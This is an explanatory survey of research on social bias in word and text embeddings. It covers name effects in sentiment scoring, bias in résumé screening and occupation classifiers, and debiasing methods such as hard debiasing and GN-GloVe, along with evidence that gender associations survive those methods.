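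In the models' internal vectors, puzzles that involved moving an object tended to lie close together, even when their rules were quite different. So did puzzles that involved recolouring or removing one. Puzzles that shared a broader idea, such as inside and outside, clustered less.

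## Sentiment scoring and recruitment with embeddings

Sentiment scorers and recruitment programs make it easy to study how an association in word vectors can lead to unequal treatment, because researchers can change a name or a pronoun in the text and measure how much the result changes. Sentiment scorers rate how positive a text is, and companies use them to follow opinions in reviews and on social media. Recruitment programs rank or classify candidates by their written profiles.

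### How a name changes a sentiment score

ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial by Speer, a developer of the project's word vectors, builds a sentiment scorer from standard parts. It takes published GloVe vectors and a well-known list of positive and negative words, then trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier learns one weight for each of the 300 numbers in a vector, plus a constant b:

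score(word) = w · v + b = log [P(positive) / P(negative)]

On words it had not seen in training, the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time. *World-famous* scores 6.9 and *totalitarian* scores −10.9. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| this example is pretty cool | 3.89 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
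| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |
| meh, this example sucks | −1.18 |

The four sentences about names differ only in their last word, so the name accounts for the whole difference in their scores. Since each sentence has four words, *Emily* scores 4 × 2.70 = 10.8 points higher than *Shaniqua*, about the same as the gap between *world-famous* and *fragile*. The classifier's odds that a word is positive are about 49,000 times higher for *Emily*.

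The training list was meant to cover only opinions, but the classifier also scores names, because it finds a direction from negative words to positive ones and every word in the table has a position along it. Caliskan and colleagues had found that European American names lie closer to pleasant words. The classifier turns that association into a number that another program might use.

Such short sentences exaggerate the effect. In a hundred-word review, replacing a single *Shaniqua* with *Emily* would raise the score by only about 0.1. But other words, such as *Mexican* in a restaurant review, may recur throughout a text. "Let's go get Italian food" scores 2.04, while "Let's go get Mexican food" scores 0.39. Speer had already noticed in an analysis of reviews that Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason.

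Four names are too few to establish a pattern, so Speer scored 153 names typical of white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim people. A name's group accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in scores. Speer measured the bias by the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them, which was 13.0 for GloVe and 15.6 for word2vec's Google News vectors. With ConceptNet's own vectors, which include a debiasing step, the ratio fell to 3.8, while accuracy on sentiment words rose to 97 per cent. Speer concludes that a system can be made fairer without becoming less accurate. However, ConceptNet's vectors also draw on a database of facts about words, so the debiasing may not explain the higher accuracy.

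### Scores from 219 submissions

Speer built one deliberately simple scorer, while Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems that 50 teams had submitted to a competition. The systems scored tweets from 0 to 1 for the writer's anger, fear, joy, sadness or overall positivity (valence). The researchers also gave the teams 8,640 sentences to score, and explained their purpose only after the competition. These sentences came in matched versions, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with *dad*. To test for racial bias, they used first names from Caliskan and colleagues' lists.

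For each submission, they checked whether one group's sentences consistently got higher scores. Because they ran 438 of these tests, they required a probability below about 0.0001 before calling a difference significant. These are the numbers of submissions in each category:

| Task | No gender difference | Higher for women | Higher for men | No race difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
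|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

In total, 52 submissions showed no significant gender difference and 33 showed no significant race difference. The race differences were more consistent than the gender differences. Most systems rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful and sadder, and sentences with European American names as more joyful and positive.

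The differences were small. Where they were significant, they averaged 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, and those for race were mostly around 0.01. The largest difference for a single pair of sentences was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether an average shift of under 3 per cent would matter in practice. It could matter if a company acts only on messages above a certain anger score, because a small shift would move some messages past that score.

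The submissions without a significant difference between genders were not necessarily fairer. Most did badly on the real tweets. On the four emotion tasks, changing the gender shifted their scores by about 0.04, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the other submissions. The increases and decreases cancelled out, so these systems favoured neither gender overall.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not tell how much of the bias came from word vectors, because the teams also used lists of emotion words and different training methods. Their own baseline, which used no embeddings and learned only from individual words in the labelled tweets, also showed small differences. For race, these were under 0.002, and on four of the five tasks they went in the opposite direction from those of most submissions. The labelled tweets therefore probably do not explain the racial pattern in the submissions, and the teams'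 other resources, including pretrained vectors, are a more likely source.

### John's page and Mary's page

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a hypothetical example to warn that word embeddings could bias recruitment. Someone searches for a computer science student at a university, and two students' web pages are identical except for their names, John and Mary. If the search engine uses vectors in which computing words lie closer to men's names, it may rank John's page above Mary's. They did not test a search engine, but later researchers ran very similar tests.

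In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied a simpler task that recruitment software has to perform, identifying a person's occupation. They collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that names the occupation, and trained three classifiers to predict it from the rest. One used only a list of which words appeared, another averaged the fastText vectors of those words, and the third fed the vectors into a recurrent neural network.

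Bias was measured for each occupation as the share of women whose occupation the classifier identified correctly, minus the same share for men. With averaged word vectors, this gap correlated at 0.86 with the percentage of women in the occupation. Classifiers therefore tended to be better at recognising women in mostly female occupations and men in mostly male ones.

Women were the subjects of 14.6 per cent of the surgeons' biographies in the test set. The word-list classifier recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of the female ones, so women made up 11.6 per cent of the surgeons it identified. A recruiter who relied on it would see a candidate pool even more male than the profession. If a later classifier drew its candidates from that pool, women's share would shrink again.

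Embeddings cannot be the only cause, since the word list uses no vectors and its correlation was 0.85, almost the same as for word vectors. Any classifier trained on these biographies can learn that *she* makes *surgeon* less likely. But word vectors did make the predictions more sensitive to gender. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped words such as *he* and *she*, the prediction changed for 12.2 per cent of biographies with averaged vectors, 5.5 per cent with the word list and 4.6 per cent with the neural network.

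They also tried removing names, pronouns and titles, which researchers call scrubbing. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but their correlation with the percentage of women was still 0.71 for word vectors and 0.74 for the other two. Scrubbed biographies still contain clues to gender, such as the words *women*, *husband* and *mother*. Given equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, a neural network used such words to predict gender correctly 68 per cent of the time.

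In another test, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained the neural network on scrubbed biographies, so it never saw the word *she*, then gave it biographies that included the word. The network still put a lot of weight on *she*. They attribute this to the embedding, which gives *she* a vector similar to those of words the network had seen. A program that learned only from a word list would have no weight for a word missing from its training data. Gender could therefore still influence a program that uses embeddings if the training text is scrubbed but the applications are not.

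### Ranking résumés by cosine

Many recruitment programs rank candidates rather than classify them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a common core of modern matching systems. Its pipeline turns each résumé and job description into a text embedding and ranks résumés by their cosine similarity to the job description.

*National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening* (2023) used word2vec, which gives each word a fixed vector, to match job postings with résumés from different countries, and found bias by national origin. Giving less weight to words strongly tied to one country improved both fairness and accuracy.

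Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three text embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B. They used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They gave each résumé a first name typical of Black men, Black women, White men or White women, and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. The design resembles Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with employers.

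For each job description, they selected the 10 per cent of résumés with the highest cosine similarity and tested whether any group appeared too often. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests per comparison. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each group had a significant advantage:

| Names compared | First group favoured (%) | Second group favoured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White, Black | 85.1 | 8.6 |
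| Male, female | 51.9 | 11.1 |
| White male, Black male | 100 | 0 |
| White female, Black female | 48.1 | 25.9 |
| Black female, Black male | 66.7 | 14.8 |
| White male, White female | 18.5 | 25.9 |
| White, Black (equally common names) | 22.2 | 51.9 |

(The figures in the first row do not correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27, so readers should treat them as approximate.)

The last row suggests that the main result, in the first row, depends heavily on how common a name is. For their main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in text as the Black names, to mirror the American population. When they chose equally common names instead, the models favoured Black names more often than White ones. Favouring common names could still harm Black applicants if their names tend to be rarer, but the result is weak evidence that the models associate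 Black names with poor candidates. The disadvantage of Black men relative to Black women is harder to explain by frequency, because those two sets of names were about equally common.

The results also did not follow stereotypes about jobs. Female names had an advantage for engineering jobs, although only 15 per cent of American workers in that category are women. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male as a general default. When the résumés were shortened to a name and a job title, 85 per cent of gender tests showed a significant difference, up from 63 per cent, presumably because the name then made up more of the text. The whole increase came from tests that favoured female names.

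A statistically significant difference may also be very small. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for recruitment, at first found a p-value near zero for a difference of 0.0046 in average cosine similarity. The test had treated hundreds of millions of comparisons as independent, although they came from a few thousand biographies. Wilson and Caliskan's pools contained each résumé under 80 names, so their tests may overstate significance for a similar reason.

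Changing any word in a document can change its score, even if the word has nothing to do with a group. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, compared name swaps with other edits in ColBERT, a search model that keeps a vector for every token. Swapping names changed the score by 11 per cent on average, and edits with invented strings of letters changed it by 14 per cent. Kong tested one model in a nonstandard configuration, with only five pairs for each kind of edit. But the comparison shows why a name audit needs a control, because score changes are evidence of bias against a group only if they consistently disadvantage that group.

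The direction of a bias also does not always indicate its size, as in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026). Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues at Malt, a platform for freelancers, generated 4,019 artificial profiles in five languages. For 669 of them, they made a twin that differed only in the grammatical gender of words such as pronouns and job titles. They then used eleven embedding models to rank both versions for 200 projects.

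In English, where the masculine and feminine versions of a profile differed by only a few pronouns, their ranks differed by less than half a place on average with every model. Dutch profiles hardly moved either. French, Spanish and German mark gender on many more words, and the average shift in those languages ranged from 80 to 525 places. Most of those shifts were too far down the list for a recruiter to notice, but the top ten changed as well. With E5 base, a widely used model, both versions of a French profile made the top ten in only 20 per cent of the cases where at least one did, and the masculine version nearly always ranked higher. The model that was best at finding suitable candidates, a version of Arctic Embed, also moved French profiles by 114 places on average, but it barely favoured either gender.

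De-Arteaga and colleagues found that swapping pronouns changed 12 per cent of predictions, which looks inconsistent with the English result, but the two systems work differently. The biography classifier had learned from examples in which gender helped to predict the occupation. A program that ranks by cosine similarity compares whole texts, and a few pronouns make up little of a profile. Jouanneau and colleagues did not test names.

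Results for embeddings do not predict how a chat model will treat job applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared chat models' yes-or-no answers to questions about résumés that matched except for the candidate's apparent gender or race. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the oldest models tested, was the only one that favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points, and the only one that favoured White names. Later models showed no gap or favoured women and Black candidates.

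### Nine embeddings and a biased employer

Companies may also train a program on their own past decisions, which may have been unfair. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) studied how different embeddings behave in this situation and compared two ways of reducing the bias.

The recruitment experiment used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 artificial CVs. Each has a short biography, a few facts such as education and experience, and two suitability scores, one fair and one deliberately biased by gender. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the biased score, because a real company would rarely have a fair one, and kept the fair score for checking the results.

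The nine embeddings range from older to newer models. The researchers averaged the fixed word vectors from GloVe and fastText over each biography, and did the same with the contextual embeddings from BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet. Two more models were fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors, and the last two were OpenAI's commercial text embeddings.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys first trained a network to predict gender from embedded biographies. Its accuracy was between 97 and 99.5 per cent on the original biographies. With names, pronouns and titles removed, accuracy fell to between 74.5 per cent for fastText and 80.2 per cent for OpenAI's larger model, still far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. More capable embeddings may capture subtler clues, although the other seven models were all within about three points of fastText. Some of the clues may come from the occupations themselves,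 because FairCVdb balances gender only within broad sectors. When De-Arteaga and colleagues balanced every occupation by gender, accuracy was 68 per cent.

The researchers then compared scrubbing with adversarial training, which tries to remove gender inside the network. A shared part of the network turns each CV into a new vector. One branch uses this vector to predict the suitability score, and another uses it to predict gender. Training adjusts the gender branch to predict better, but reverses the sign of the adjustment that it passes back to the shared part. The shared part therefore learns to minimise

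error in the score − λ × error in predicting gender

where λ sets how strongly the training penalises gender information. If it works, the shared vector keeps what is useful for the score and loses what reveals gender.

To judge the results, they took the 100 best candidates by the fair score, who were almost evenly divided between men and women, and checked how many of them each network also ranked in its top 100. Averaging over the nine embeddings gives:

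| Biographies | Training | Best men found (%) | Best women found (%) | Smaller gender as a share of the larger in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 93 | 40 | 0.28 |
| Original | adversarial | 91 | 61 | 0.55 |
| Scrubbed | ordinary | 82 | 66 | 0.75 |
| Scrubbed | adversarial | 88 | 69 | 0.76 |

With the original biographies and ordinary training, the networks missed most of the best women. Adversarial training helped with every embedding, but scrubbing the text helped more. Scrubbing cut the difference between men and women from 54 points to 16, and adversarial training cut it to 31. If anything, this comparison favoured the original biographies, because when the researchers chose between trained versions of a network, they accepted up to 30 per cent more error in exchange for fairness with the original text, but only 10 per cent with the scrubbed text.

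Combining scrubbing with adversarial training found more of the best candidates of each gender but did not make the results reliably fairer. The difference between men and women narrowed for five embeddings and widened for four. MPNet did best overall with both methods, finding 88 per cent of the best men and 75 per cent of the best women. Each candidate counts for about two percentage points, so small differences between embeddings mean little. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can complement scrubbing but cannot replace it.

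The unfairness in this experiment came from the biased scores, and the networks could reproduce it because the embeddings made gender easy to recover from the text. That information would have been much less useful for predicting fair scores. Real CVs are messier than those in the experiment and contain more kinds of clues to gender, such as women's clubs or colleges.

### Evidence from products

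Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example from a real company. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team had been building programs since 2014 that rated applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system did not treat men and women equally for technical jobs. It penalised résumés containing the word *women's*, as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as *executed* and *captured*, which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

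Researchers often cite Amazon's recruiting tool in papers about embeddings, but nobody has shown that it used them. Dastin's report does not mention embeddings. It describes 500 models that learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés, which a program could do with a simple word list. De-Arteaga and colleagues' word-list classifier shows that such a program can be just as biased as one that uses embeddings.

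The tool's harm is also uncertain. Dastin's account relies on five anonymous people familiar with the project, who said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not deny that they saw the recommendations. The tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin does not identify anyone who lost out on a job because of the tool.

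More direct evidence of name effects comes from Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. In ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, Speer reports that it gave higher toxicity scores to names such as *DeShawn*. Speer admits getting some details of the system wrong but argues that it learned the same biases as word2vec. The Perspective team replied that the higher scores came from how the system handled words missing from its vocabulary, which included all the typical white American names but not *DeShawn*. If so, the cause was a missing entry rather than an association learned from text, but the effect on people with those names would have been the same.

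Outsiders can rarely run such tests on recruitment software because most vendors keep it closed. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that no one had independently audited commercial résumé screening tools for race or gender bias. One vendor had cooperated with researchers on an audit that found no unfair impact, but the result depended on assumptions that make it hard to apply to other products. Applicants may not even know that a program ranked them.

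## Removing the gender direction, and what remained

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to correct the word vectors themselves so that every program built on them would benefit, whereas scrubbing biographies or retraining a classifier corrects one program at a time. Their method, hard debiasing, finds a gender direction and removes it from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition. By their own measure, it worked very well. But *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that words previously associated with women still lay close to one another afterwards, as did words previously associated with men.

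### Ten pairs and one direction

The step from *he* to *she* gives one estimate of the gender direction, but single pairs are noisy because words can have other meanings. *Man* can also be a verb or an exclamation, and *grandfather* can mean to exempt someone from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: *she* and *he*, *her* and *his*, *woman* and *man*, *Mary* and *John*, *herself* and *himself*, *daughter* and *son*, *mother* and *father*, *gal* and *guy*, *girl* and *boy*, and *female* and *male*.

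For each pair, they subtracted the midpoint of the two word vectors from each vector, which leaves two vectors of equal length pointing in opposite directions. They then ran principal component analysis on all the resulting vectors and took the first component, the main direction of variation, as the gender direction, g.

In the Google News vectors, g accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation among the pairs, far more than any other component. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) trained word2vec on Wikipedia and on a large collection of news reports, and the first component accounted for only a little over 40 per cent.

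Bolukbasi and colleagues measure direct bias using the cosine between a word's vector and the gender direction g. Across 327 occupations, the absolute value of this cosine averaged 0.08. The square of the cosine is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along g, so an occupation at that average has less than 1 per cent of its squared length along g.

### Neutralise and equalise

Hard debiasing changes the vectors in two steps. The first, neutralising, subtracts the part of a word's vector that lies along g and stretches the rest back to length 1:

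new w = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

In an invented three-dimensional space whose first dimension is gender, *nurse* might be (0.48, 0.80, 0.36). Neutralising sets its first number to zero and rescales the others, giving (0, 0.91, 0.41).

That is not enough to put every neutral word at the same distance from both words of a gendered pair. In the Google News vectors, *babysit* is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, and part of the difference lies outside g. The second step, equalising, gives the two words the same coordinates outside g, by averaging, and places them at opposite points along it. In the invented space:

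| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| grandmother | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | (0.62, 0.72, 0.32) |
| grandfather | (−0.28, 0.96, 0) | (−0.62, 0.72, 0.32) |
| cosine of *babysit* with grandmother | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| cosine of *babysit* with grandfather | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Here *babysit* is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has no gender component at all, yet it starts out closer to *grandmother*.

Equalising also erases useful differences. A language program should expect "to grandfather a regulation" more often than "to grandmother a regulation", and equalised vectors make that harder. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a gentler alternative, soft debiasing. It looks for a single linear transformation T of the whole space that minimises

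change in the dot products between all words + λ × gender component left in the neutral words

A very large λ leads back to neutralising, and they used 0.2.

### The words left alone

Words such as *queen* and *father* have to keep their gender, so someone must decide which words to exempt. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched a dictionary for definitions containing words such as *female*, *man* or *sister*, then picked 218 words to exempt from the results by hand. When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral. *Vest* therefore lost its gender component, although the dictionary defines it as a men's undergarment.

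"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" describes its choice of exempt words as subjective, and parts of the list are surprising. It includes *maid*, *housewife*, *handyman* and *ballerina*, as well as *deer* and *lion*. A classifier trained on the list then labeled all 3 million entries in the Google News vectors, bringing the total to 6,449 exempt words. Its F-score, which combines how many of the gendered words it found with how many of the words it picked were correct, was only 0.63 out of 1.

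### From 19 per cent to 6

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the result with the pair generator that had produced *sewing* and *carpentry*. Before debiasing, most of the ten crowd workers saw a stereotype in 19 per cent of the top 150 pairs. After hard debiasing, this fell to 6 per cent, while the number of pairs they found appropriate stayed about the same. "He is to doctor as she is to what?" now gave *physician* instead of *nurse*. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

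The method was almost certain to pass this test, because equalised words such as *she* and *he* differ only along g, and neutralised words have no component along g. The difference between two neutralised words is therefore at right angles to the difference between *she* and *he*, and the pair scores zero. The pair *sewing* and *carpentry* cannot appear on the new list, no matter how strongly the rest of their vectors reflects who sews and who builds. Every pair on that list contains at least one exempted word, and the stereotyped pairs include *hostess* and *bartender*, *ballerina* and *dancer*, and *maid* and *housekeeper*.

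After hard debiasing, the vectors performed about as well as before on standard tests. Scores on two sets of human similarity ratings went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and accuracy on grammatical analogies stayed at 57.0 per cent. These results suggest that the method moved most word vectors very little.

### One coordinate for gender

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, had two objections to hard debiasing. If the classifier wrongly exempts a word or fails to exempt one, the mistake carries over into the vectors. And some fields, such as medicine, need the gender information that the method discards. Their alternative, gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), collects this information in the last coordinate of each vector during training, so that a user can keep it or drop it. The program minimises

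GloVe's usual error + 0.8 × separation term + 0.8 × neutrality term

The separation term decreases as words that are male by definition move away from words that are female by definition in the last coordinate. The neutrality term uses the other coordinates, where the average difference between paired words such as *waiter* and *waitress* serves as a gender direction. This term grows with the square of each neutral word's component along that direction. The program re-estimates the direction at the start of every pass through the text.

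Zhao and colleagues trained the vectors on Wikipedia and measured how far occupation words leaned along the line from *he* to *she*. The average was 0.080 with ordinary GloVe, 0.052 with GN-GloVe and 0.019 with hard debiasing. GN-GloVe better separated pairs that differ in gender by definition from stereotyped pairs. In each of 440 questions, a program had to choose the pair most like *he* and *she*. The options were a definitional pair (*waiter* and *waitress*), a stereotyped pair (*doctor* and *nurse*) and two unrelated pairs. The program chose the definitional pair 97.7 per cent of the time with GN-GloVe, 84.1 per cent with hard debiasing and 80.2 per cent with ordinary GloVe.

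However, GN-GloVe had been trained on most of those definitional pairs. On the 40 questions built from two pairs it had not been trained on, GN-GloVe scored 75 per cent, hard-debiased GloVe 25 per cent and ordinary GloVe 57.5 per cent. The low score for hard debiasing suggests that it can damage gendered words missing from its lists, though the evidence comes from only two pairs.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a program that decides whom a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", *he* refers to the CEO, which fits the stereotype. Replacing *he* with *she* makes the sentence go against it. With ordinary GloVe, the program scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fitted stereotypes. Hard debiasing cut the gap to 15.7 points, GN-GloVe to 20.5, and GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate to 16.1. Scores on ordinary text fell by less than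 one point. Both methods therefore reduced the bias in the program's output, although about half of it remained.

### Recovering the old lean

Gonen and Goldberg asked whether the debiased vectors still contained the information that the two methods were meant to remove. They took the published vectors from both papers, left out words gendered by definition, and measured how far every other word leaned towards *he* or *she* in the corresponding vectors without debiasing. Then they tried to recover that lean from the debiased vectors alone.

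First they took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, and used a clustering program (k-means) to divide them into two groups by closeness, without gender labels. If the lean had vanished, the groups should have matched the original lean for about half the words. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the lean of 4,000 others.

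They also counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male and compared this with the word's own original lean, for the whole vocabulary and for a list of professions. The results were:

| Test | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching the original lean (%) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier accuracy (%) | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
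| Correlation of lean with neighbours, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Neither method did better on every test. GN-GloVe broke up the clusters more, but the classifier was almost as accurate with GN-GloVe vectors as with ordinary GloVe vectors.

Gonen and Goldberg also ran three association tests (WEAT) from Caliskan and colleagues. They used first names in place of words such as *girl* and *brother*, which the debiasing methods handle well. Men's names were still significantly associated with careers, mathematics and science. For hard debiasing, the probability of such a result by chance was about zero for careers, 0.00016 for mathematics and 0.047 for science, which is borderline. For GN-GloVe, all three probabilities were below 0.01.

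Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured how strong the associations were, which those probabilities do not show. They used their own version of hard debiasing, which removes two directions instead of one. The effect size for the association of men's names with careers fell from 1.74 to 1.15 in vectors trained on news and from 1.88 to 1.67 in vectors trained on Wikipedia. The association of men with mathematics, which they tested with ordinary gendered words, disappeared in the news vectors but only fell from 1.64 to 1.05 in the Wikipedia vectors.

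*Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) repeated the clustering test on three sets of Dutch vectors. In two of them, the program recovered the words' gender lean almost perfectly both before and after hard debiasing. In the third, it was right only 61 per cent of the time even before debiasing, so strongly gendered words do not form tight clusters in every embedding. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* reports that most debiasing methods did no better than the original model on a similar test with professions.

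### Why neighbours stay neighbours

The invented vectors show how the clusters survive. Let *nurse* be (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) again, and let *receptionist* be (0.60, 0.64, 0.48). Both have length 1 and both lean strongly towards women. Their cosine is

0.48 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.48 = 0.973

Neutralising removes the first coordinate and rescales the rest, so *nurse* becomes (0, 0.912, 0.410) and *receptionist* becomes (0, 0.800, 0.600). Their cosine is now

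0.912 × 0.800 + 0.410 × 0.600 = 0.976

Neither *nurse* nor *receptionist* has any gender component left, but the two words are slightly closer together than before. A program given the information that *receptionist* was originally associated with women can use this closeness to predict the same about *nurse*.

Real vectors have 300 dimensions and mostly much smaller gender components, so removing one direction usually changes even less. If two words each have a cosine of 0.08 with g, neutralising subtracts only 0.0064 from their dot product before rescaling. Gonen and Goldberg also argue more generally that most pairs of words keep their similarity almost by definition, so the shape of the space hardly changes.

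Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described the problem and named it indirect bias, meaning associations between neutral words that arise from gender. They measured it as the share of two words' similarity that disappears when g does:

gender share = (cosine before − cosine after) / cosine before

Their example placed occupations on a line from *football* to *softball*. These were the five furthest towards *softball*:

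| Before debiasing | Gender share of similarity to *softball* (%) | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| pitcher | −1 | pitcher |
| bookkeeper | 20 | infielder |
| receptionist | 67 | major leaguer |
| registered nurse | 29 | bookkeeper |
| waitress | 35 | investigator |

Hard debiasing clearly helped here, since baseball words replaced *receptionist* and *waitress*. But for the invented *nurse* and *receptionist* vectors, the same formula gives a gender share of −0.3 per cent. A shared association with women can account for much of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*, because the two have little else in common. Nurses and receptionists are alike in many other ways, so removing g leaves nearly all of their similarity in place. The method therefore reduces indirect bias between otherwise unrelated words but does little about groups of similar words.

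In a footnote, Gonen and Goldberg credit Bolukbasi and colleagues with noticing indirect bias, but object that they treated it as a nuance and did not measure its extent before and after debiasing. Bolukbasi and colleagues had said that they had no ground truth to measure it against.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved a theorem about vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence table perfectly. Removing the differences between chosen pairs, such as *man* and *woman*, from these vectors gives the same result as training on a corpus where every other word is equally associated with both members of each pair. The guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. *Nurse* could still be more associated with *policewoman* than with *policeman*, because the difference between those two vectors may not match the difference between *woman* and *man*.

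Hard debiasing does not fully meet the theorem's conditions even for its own ten pairs. It removes only the main component of the ten pairs' differences, whereas the proof requires removing every direction that those differences span. It also rescales all vectors to length 1 first, which discards information about the original table.

Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested whether the remaining gender information is hard to remove because it follows a curve instead of a straight line. They built a version of hard debiasing that can remove curved patterns and tried it with five kinds of curve. It did about as well as the original on association tests, professions and indirect bias, and they conclude that a straight direction captures gender bias well. But their version also learns gender from a short list of pairs, so it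 has no more information than the original about links such as the one between *nurse* and *receptionist*.

### Stereotype or subject matter

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, argue that the clusters that remain after debiasing may reflect relations other than gender, such as types of occupation, that happen to coincide with stereotypes. They also suggest that the debiasing may have been incomplete. They say the clusters are not evidence against measuring bias with cosines until someone separates these explanations.

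The words give this objection some support. The ones that leaned most towards men include *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*, and the ones that leaned most towards women include *bra*, *mums* and *breastfeeding*. A clustering program could divide such a list fairly well by separating sport from clothes and childcare. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about *mathematician* and *geometry*, which both lean strongly male but are similar because both concern mathematics.

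Gonen and Goldberg did not run a control that would help settle the question. The test would be to take the words that differ most along an unrelated direction, such as small to large, remove that direction and see whether the two groups still separate. If they did, clusters would survive the removal of almost any direction, and their survival would be weak evidence of anything particular to gender.

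Gonen and Goldberg's classifier result is harder to dismiss, because it does not matter to a job applicant why the information is there. A recruitment program trained on biased decisions could learn to mark down *receptionist* and then also mark down *nurse*, whether the two words are close because of gender or because of the work. They regard this as the real danger and call stereotyped analogies "party tricks" by comparison.

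However, the objection does undermine 50 per cent as a target for the clustering test, because vectors that reached it might have lost the information that nurses and midwives do similar work. Gonen and Goldberg have shown that a program can recover words' original gender lean from debiased vectors, but their tests do not show how much of the similarity the program relies on is a stereotype worth removing.

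### Searching without a list of stereotypes

All these tests start from a bias researchers already had in mind. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that looks for biases without being given one to test. It takes a long list of American first names and sorts their vectors into 12 groups by closeness. It also sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, which turn out to cover subjects such as food, jobs and sport. Within each category, it picks the three words that lean most towards each group of names.

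Picking the most extreme words will always find some associations, even by chance. To test for this, the program repeats the search 10,000 times, each time randomly rotating all the word vectors while leaving the names where they are. It counts an association only if random rotations rarely produce one as strong, and it also corrects for the hundreds of associations tested.

In the Google News vectors, the program found 235 significant associations. It used no information about gender, race or age, but the groups of names differed on all three. To check the associations, Swinger and colleagues showed crowd workers sets of three words and asked which group of names society would stereotypically link them with. For the twelve strongest categories, the workers' most common choice matched the program's 72 per cent of the time, although they usually had about eight groups to choose from. For GloVe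 vectors trained on web text, which had 442 significant associations, the match was only 48 per cent, so many of those associations may not be familiar stereotypes.

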